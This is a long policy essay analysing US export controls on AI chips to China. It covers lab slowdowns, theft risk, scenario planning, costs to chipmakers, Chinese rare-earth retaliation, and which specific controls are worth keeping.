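American companies may use a lead over China to race each other. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently winning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because staying in front also pushes them to go faster.

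A laboratory that slows down alone can use only its lead over its nearest competitor. If that competitor is American and two months behind, the laboratory can work at half speed for four months before the competitor catches up, even if China is nine months behind. The leading American companies can use their longer lead over China only if they slow down together. Export controls can't make that happen, because they don't slow any American company.

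Amodei's answer is coordination, and the heads of several rival companies quickly supported him. But he acknowledges that some useful kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult and need the government's help. A law binding every American laboratory would largely solve the problem. Without one, each company has to trust that the others are slowing down too, which is one reason Amodei began with evaluators who can check whether they are.

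Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that legislation could also lose the United States the contest over whose AI other countries build on. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China, had three billion downloads in six months, and many developing countries are building on Chinese AI. Leavy fears that requiring tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model, would prevent American companies from offering open alternatives. Pacing as Parrack defines it would do less damage to American companies' position in this contest than rules on releases, because it limits research while companies keep deploying AI.

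### Theft and copying

Parrack argues that pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by copying model weights or research secrets, and he cites a 2024 RAND study as evidence that laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state.

Slowing down also gives thieves more time. If the chance of a successful theft is 3 per cent a month, an illustrative figure, the chance is 24 per cent over nine months and 42 per cent over 18. A laboratory that doubles its time in the lead would have to cut the monthly risk by about half to stay as safe as before. It makes sense to spend the first months of a slowdown on security, because that lowers the risk in every later month.

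Ordinary copying, by contrast, lets a lead buy more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slower progress at American companies would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to copy. Suppose 40 per cent of Chinese progress comes from copying and falls in proportion to American progress. If American laboratories halve their speed, Chinese ones fall to 80 per cent of theirs. A nine-month American lead then lasts 30 months and yields 15 extra months, instead of the nine it would yield without copying. The 40 per cent figure is invented, and Chinese laboratories wouldn't slow down until they had copied what was already available. Still, slowing down is less risky for the United States the more Chinese laboratories depend on American models.

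### The controls and an agreement with China

Only an agreement with China could remove the limit that the lead places on pacing, but the controls may make such an agreement harder to reach. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to slow China down. Shultz similarly argued from the American side that such recommendations inflame tensions with the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety.

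Anthropic has argued that a large lead would give Washington more leverage over China in talks about safety. This is plausible, because a country that is far behind has more to lose if the race continues. But a mutual slowdown would also preserve the American lead, and the larger that lead, the more an agreement would look to Beijing like a promise to stay behind. Bauschard adds that China could see a growing lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out, and cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while it still could.

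Amodei's position also limits what Washington can offer. The obvious concession is relief from the chip controls, but he wants to keep them throughout. The remaining concession is an American slowdown, which gives Washington less leverage if American companies have already promised to slow down whatever China does. Smith puts more weight on fear than on leverage, and argues that China's leaders need to become properly scared of AI. A government that feared losing control of its own AI systems would have a reason to slow down even if it distrusted Washington.

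Distrust matters less if each side can check what the other is doing. Douglas reported that Amodei wants any agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. Amodei has said that both countries could probably sign a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example. Such a ban would be useful, but it wouldn't slow AI research or extend the time available. For a broader agreement, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. The controls leave China with fewer chips for a secret project, but they also push some of the trade into smuggling, which inspectors would have trouble tracing.

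So far the controls haven't prevented modest cooperation. In September 2026, around President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires neither country to give anything up, so it is weak evidence about whether they could agree to slow down.

### The record since October 2022

For most of the first four years of the controls, American companies used their lead to build better models as fast as they could. They also researched alignment, and Amodei says Anthropic always gave it a substantial share of its effort. The results fall well short of what he thinks powerful AI will require. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Smith reported. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best.

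OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 mostly followed safety failures. The first deliberate attempts to use the time differently came that autumn, when Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encouraged similar steps across the industry.

If Amodei is right about 2023, using the lead earlier would have achieved little and might have left none for 2026. On his account, the controls were useful in those years mainly because they helped preserve the lead until developers had models worth studying. That defence holds only if developers use the lead soon. In September he gave six to 12 months for a much more dangerous swarm of agents, a period that ends between March and September 2027. New limits on chip sales would not start to weaken Chinese models until the end of 2027, so any slowdown before then has to use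 the lead that American laboratories already have.

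## What remains of the case without an AGI window

If AI never gives one country a decisive advantage, Washington will have no particular moment at which to use its lead, and it will have to justify the controls by what they achieve in ordinary years. Many of the benefits that supporters claim, such as weaker Chinese cyber operations or a stronger American economy, don't depend on AGI. But the downsides also recur every year, and without a decisive event there is no single large benefit to offset them.

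### Three questions about the future of AI

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when Washington imposed the first AI chip controls. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the government, set out a way to make AI policy without knowing how the technology will develop. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

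Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. This is what Sullivan and Feldman recommend on chips in each:

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain as far as Washington can enforce them | Protect computing power, model weights and key staff |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Controls are nearly useless if China has good chips of its own, but otherwise buy some time | No specific advice on chips |
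| Plateau, hard to copy | Keep the controls, without hindering the spread of American AI abroad | Keep critical parts of the technology in the United States |
| Plateau, easy to copy | Controls bring less benefit and may hurt American AI abroad | No specific advice on chips |

Even if AI plateaus, Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls as long as China is racing and breakthroughs are hard to copy. In late 2026, how hard they are to copy depends on the kind of breakthrough, because China is months behind in models but years behind in chips. Sullivan and Feldman note that software may be easy to copy when hardware and infrastructure are not. If AI plateaued, the two countries would then have similar models, but the United States could run many more copies of them.

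The answers can also change. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. They advise the government to plan for the world it thinks most likely, then check how badly each policy would turn out in other possible worlds and whether the policy could be reversed. By that test, selling chips is riskier than withholding them, because Washington can't recover chips already sold by cancelling a licence. But lifting a ban wouldn't undo the help it had given Chinese chipmakers either.

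### The argument for loosening the controls

A month after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* (2026) used the first of the three questions to defend President Trump's decision to license the H200. Brookings argued that a blockade might give American companies a permanent advantage if superintelligence were only a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had. Otherwise, it argued, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave that segment to Chinese suppliers.

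This is reasonable as a conditional claim. A smaller benefit justifies smaller sacrifices, so anyone who stops expecting superintelligence should want weaker controls. But it doesn't follow that the controls should be removed. The policy Brookings defended still withheld Nvidia's Blackwell chips and capped sales of the H200. Showing that this policy is too strict or too lax requires weighing the remaining benefits against the sacrifices, which Brookings did only briefly. Sullivan and Feldman, whom it cited in support, would keep the controls even if AI progress plateaued, if China were racing and found it hard to catch up.

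Brookings also claimed that AI had plateaued, writing that scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. It expected future progress to come from useful applications such as coding and legal tools. This assessment was out of date within the year. By November 2026, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

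That doesn't prove superintelligence is near. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories think it could arrive in three to five years if scaling keeps working, but fast progress could still stop short of it. Progress could also stay fast without opening a window, if China follows closely enough that no American lead has lasting effects. Brookings treated the absence of imminent superintelligence as stagnation, but the controls are worth much more if progress is fast without a window than if it stagnates.

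At the pace of late 2026, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a model seven months behind the leader can complete tasks about a quarter as long. If the doubling time were two years, the same model could complete tasks about four-fifths as long, and few users would notice the difference. If progress stopped completely, China would soon have equally good models, and the controls would matter only by limiting how many copies it could run.

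### A yearly account

Without a single prize to aim for, Washington can ask every year whether to keep each control. It should do so if:

benefit of another year's restriction > cost of that restriction + harm it does to later years

Each term covers everything that follows from one year's decision. If Nvidia refuses to sell China a chip in 2027 that would have worked until 2031, the benefit includes denying China all the work the chip would have done. A ban harms later years mainly by helping Chinese chipmakers, which makes future controls less effective.

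Suppose a control brings a benefit of 10 units in its first year, and the benefit shrinks by a fifth every year. Each year the control is in force, it also does 4 units of harm immediately and 1 unit of harm to later years. The benefits in the first four years are 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1 units, which all exceed the 5 units of harm. In the fifth year the benefit would fall to 4.1 units, so Washington should lift the control before then. By that point the United States has a net gain of 9.5 units, although nothing decisive has happened. A control can therefore be worth imposing even though depreciation limits how long it is worth keeping.

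If the harm to later years were 4 units a year instead of 1, only the first year would be clearly worthwhile. This harm matters more without an AGI window, because the contest then continues through the 2030s.

Nobody can estimate these terms precisely, but trying to do so forces people to say what a control is for. CSIS has warned that without well-defined measures of success, analysts count what is easy to count and swing between praising the controls and condemning them. Sullivan has moved towards a broader view of the contest. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) describes technology as the central front between the two countries, with semiconductors and biotechnology alongside AI, and argues that great powers prevail by adapting. A contest of that kind has no final year in which the leading country collects the benefits of its lead.

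### Military and cyber uses

Most missiles and drones use fairly ordinary chips that the AI controls don't cover. This weakens an argument that supporters of the controls often make, that the United States can't match China's factories in a long war and so needs better weapons, which depend on better chips. The controls matter more for work that takes large amounts of compute, such as analysing intelligence, planning operations or running many hacking agents at once.

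Even there, a national shortage may hardly affect the armed forces, because Beijing can serve them first. Suppose the Chinese military needs 2 per cent of the country's AI compute. If the controls removed 70 per cent of the national supply, the military could still meet that need with just under 7 per cent of what was left. The shortage would fall on shops, banks and start-ups. A small buyer can also turn to smugglers. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, reported that Chinese military and affiliated institutions had bought small batches of Nvidia's best chips from sellers inside China.

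China's military can't get a model that no Chinese laboratory has trained, though, so a delay in civilian AI also delays military AI. In cyber security, the head start in fixing software flaws recurs with each new generation of models, but disappears once models stop improving.

Anthropic also warns that if authoritarian countries lead in AI, the best models will "enable automated repression at scale". Watching a whole population with capable models would take a lot of compute, so a shortage might limit surveillance more than it would limit weapons research. But the security services would presumably also be among the first to get compute.

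None of these benefits depends on China seeking AGI, since a government that only wants better hacking tools needs the same chips. Growing Chinese chip production would weaken these benefits, starting with the uses Beijing values most. The military case is therefore good for controls that hold down China's total compute or delay its best models, but poor for controls that try to stop the armed forces from getting a few thousand chips.

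### The economic advantage from more compute

RAND expects America's larger stock of chips to help transform its economy even if Chinese models are equally good. That is a reason for the United States to own many chips, but not yet a reason to stop China from owning them, because American companies don't become more productive when Chinese companies have to wait for servers.

While chips are scarce, the controls can still help American companies get more chips or pay less for them, because every chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China is available to someone else. This gain would end once factories could meet everyone's demand.

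The controls might also weaken Chinese competition with American AI companies, but there is little sign of this abroad. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese companies made four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Low prices were a large part of these models' appeal. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users. Companies outside China can run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips, so a chip shortage in China does little to keep those models out of foreign markets.

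Without an AGI window, the remaining case for the controls is relative advantage. A country whose companies can run fewer AI workers will probably grow more slowly, and over decades a smaller economy supports a smaller military. If the controls took 0.2 percentage points a year off Chinese growth for five years, an invented figure, China's economy would end up about 1 per cent smaller than otherwise. People who care only about the balance of power would count that as a modest gain, but anyone who also cares how well Chinese people live would have to count it as a loss too.

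Hsu, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, doubts that the controls have even this effect for long. He argues that denying China the H200 is "more like a speed bump than a roadblock", because the economic benefits of AI come from deployment, which can use less advanced chips if there are enough of them, and because electricity, data centres and organisation now hold China back more than access to any one chip.

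The evidence from late 2026 suggests Hsu is wrong about the present. Chinese buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, and H200 servers cost three times as much as a year earlier, which wouldn't happen if electricity were the main constraint. He may well be right about the 2030s. Suppose the economic value of compute rises with its square root, so that four times as much compute is worth twice as much. Under Rhodium Group's projections for 2030, strict enforcement would then reduce the value of China's compute by about 46 per cent if its own production grows slowly, but only 23 per cent if it grows fast. This loss would matter even if China had no interest in AGI, and China might feel the shortage more if it cared mostly about deployment.

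### Bargaining leverage

Washington could also bargain with the controls. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that American leverage from chips lasts longer than Chinese leverage from rare earths, because American chips keep improving while other countries can learn to mine and refine metals. He adds that China's purchases of weaker American chips help pay for the next generation, which keeps China dependent.

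Later events weakened both halves of the second claim. Beijing restricted imports of the H200, Nvidia stopped shipping it, and Nvidia's sales elsewhere kept rising. Camba relied on an estimate that smuggled chips made up only 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, but Grunewald has since estimated that smuggled and remotely rented chips together supply almost half. A threat to withhold chips is weaker if China can get them anyway or has decided to do without them.

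The record so far is not encouraging. On 29 September 2025 the Trump administration extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies. According to Camba, Beijing announced new licensing rules for rare earths ten days later, and the two governments then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. Washington ended up roughly where it had started, because it gave up its new restriction to end the retaliation that restriction had provoked.

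Using a control as leverage also conflicts with every other use of it, because Washington must give up the control to get something in return, and the other benefits last only while the control is in place. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that frequent policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, even though the controls depend on their cooperation. A trade could still be worthwhile if China offered something valuable, such as limits that inspectors could verify. Controls on chipmaking tools are probably better leverage than controls on chips, because a factory needs spare parts and servicing every year and China has few substitutes for the most advanced machines.

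The controls could also serve as leverage even if China isn't seeking AGI, but only if China wants American technology more than independence. That becomes less likely as China makes more of its own chips.

### Lost sales and research spending

*Decoupling Risks*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the largest estimate of the damage to American chip companies. It models what would happen if they lost the entire Chinese market for every kind of chip. They would lose about $77 billion a year, equal to 24 per cent of their 2024 revenue, and their research spending would fall by around $14 billion. There would be over 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry and almost 500,000 fewer in the rest of the economy. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of the lost sales and Chinese companies $9 billion.

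The model makes the strong assumptions that companies always spend the same share of their revenue on research, that employment falls in proportion to sales, and that nobody else buys the chips American firms can't sell to China. ITIF also says the scenario is hypothetical, because the actual controls cover only advanced chips and related technology.

Nvidia's recent licensed sales give a better idea of the amounts at stake. At $2.4 billion a quarter, they would total $9.6 billion a year, close to the $7.7 billion loss in ITIF's mildest scenario. If research spending fell in proportion, the industry would lose about $1.7 billion of its $56 billion research budget.

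Even that is probably too high, because Nvidia isn't short of money for research. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating expenses, including research, were 8 per cent of revenue, whereas ITIF assumed 17.7 per cent for research alone. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter. Losing its sales to China would have cost it less than that even if those sales had been ten times as large.

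The sales were not necessarily lost, either. Chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers were struggling to keep up with demand, as ABC News reported in December, so Nvidia could usually sell a chip to another customer. It expected revenue to grow to about $130 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 without any data-centre chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), although that quarter is a week longer than the third.

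This reply works only while the boom lasts. Nvidia's market value had fallen by more than $2 trillion since October, which suggests that investors had begun to doubt that it would last. If demand dropped, chips that China couldn't buy might go unsold, and the cost of the controls would rise sharply. A plateau in AI is one of the likelier causes of such a drop. So people who expect a plateau can't assume that chips will stay sold out, and should give lost sales more weight than the 2026 figures suggest.

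Limits on rented compute affect a different group of companies. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Suppliers may recover some of it from other customers or after obtaining licences. Still, the total is large for the first few weeks of one rule, and exceeds what Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China would bring in over a year.

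### Chinese retaliation

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent of them. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The much broader rules of October 2025 would also cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips. China has suspended them, but in November it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington's suspension of its affiliates rule ends on the same day.

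China has other options besides rare earths. In 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Intel gave up a $5.4 billion takeover the same year because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it.

Camba argues that this kind of leverage weakens with use. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan found other suppliers of rare earths and invested in mines and refineries abroad. New plants in Australia, Canada, Norway and elsewhere could greatly weaken China's position by the early 2030s, though supplies of dysprosium and terbium will grow more slowly because they are hard to separate. China's ability to retaliate is therefore a depreciating asset too. But if coercion pushes customers to find substitutes for Chinese metals, it probably pushes them to replace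 American chips as well, and Camba gives less weight to that.

The yearly account depends partly on which American measures provoke retaliation. Beijing's strongest response followed a rule that would have suddenly covered the affiliates of many Chinese companies. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that, a few days after the rule on rented compute took effect, China extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States. China may be waiting for the outcome of trade talks, but this suggests that introducing a control provokes more retaliation than keeping one. That favours old controls over new ones, at least until other countries can supply more rare earths.

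### Influence over technical standards

Technical standards let products from different companies work together, and a company whose methods become the standard has an advantage over its rivals. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Beijing already treats AI governance as a strategic export and uses its systems, standards and model regulations to influence how other countries use AI.

Export controls can weaken American influence in formal standards bodies. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some American engineers held back in meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical details might have broken the law. The Commerce Department fixed much of this problem in 2020 with a rule that allowed companies to share technology for standards work. The problem isn't a strong argument against the controls as a whole, because a narrow exemption can fix it.

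Informal standards, such as Nvidia's CUDA, are harder to protect. If Huang is right that developers rarely leave a platform, losing them to Huawei would do harm that grows slowly and lasts a long time, and that harm matters more if there is no AGI window.

The United States may lose more influence by changing its export controls unpredictably than by having them. Chatham House advises middle powers not to rely too heavily on AI infrastructure they don't control, given how often American policy changes. A stable control that allies helped design would do less damage than a milder one that Washington rewrote every year.

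### Which controls pass the test

The ban on EUV machines is the easiest control to justify. It has held back Chinese production for years, it costs American companies little, and extra demand for Chinese chips does little to make up for the missing machines. Wider controls on chipmaking tools also look worthwhile if allies join in. They limit China's total compute, which the military and economic benefits both depend on, and equipment makers replaced their earlier lost sales within a few quarters. The main drawback of wider controls is the risk of retaliation against new restrictions.

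The case for controls on high-bandwidth memory holds for now, even without an AGI window. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, and because it is in short supply worldwide, the Korean and American manufacturers can sell to other customers. The case will weaken once Chinese companies can make enough of their own memory, perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

Limits on finished chips are justified only under certain conditions. While chips are scarce, refusing to sell China the newest ones, or even the H200, has almost no downside and keeps a lot of compute out of the country. If supply catches up with demand, the downside grows. A limit that rises as Chinese chips improve would then be easier to justify on these grounds than a fixed one. If AI plateaued, there would be a reasonable case for selling China chips while withholding the tools to make them, as Thompson proposed, provided that Beijing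 let its companies buy the chips.

The case for the rule on rented compute is weaker. Hsu would concentrate controls on advanced training systems, clusters large enough to matter nationally, and sensitive military or surveillance uses. The November rule starts at the equivalent of about 760 H200s, far below the size of a nationally significant cluster. Supervised rentals would also earn money and preserve some leverage, because a supplier can cut off a rented chip at any time but not one it has sold. Chatham House recommends checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Without a window, a higher threshold with such checks would probably be better than the present rule, although someone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027 has good reason to prefer the rule as it is.

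The suspended rule on affiliates has the weakest case, because it provoked China's most serious retaliation and Washington has already traded it away once. Blacklisting companies that supply the Chinese military has few enough drawbacks to be worth keeping, even though smugglers will get some chips through. Extending the list to every affiliate should probably wait until the United States can buy its magnets outside China.
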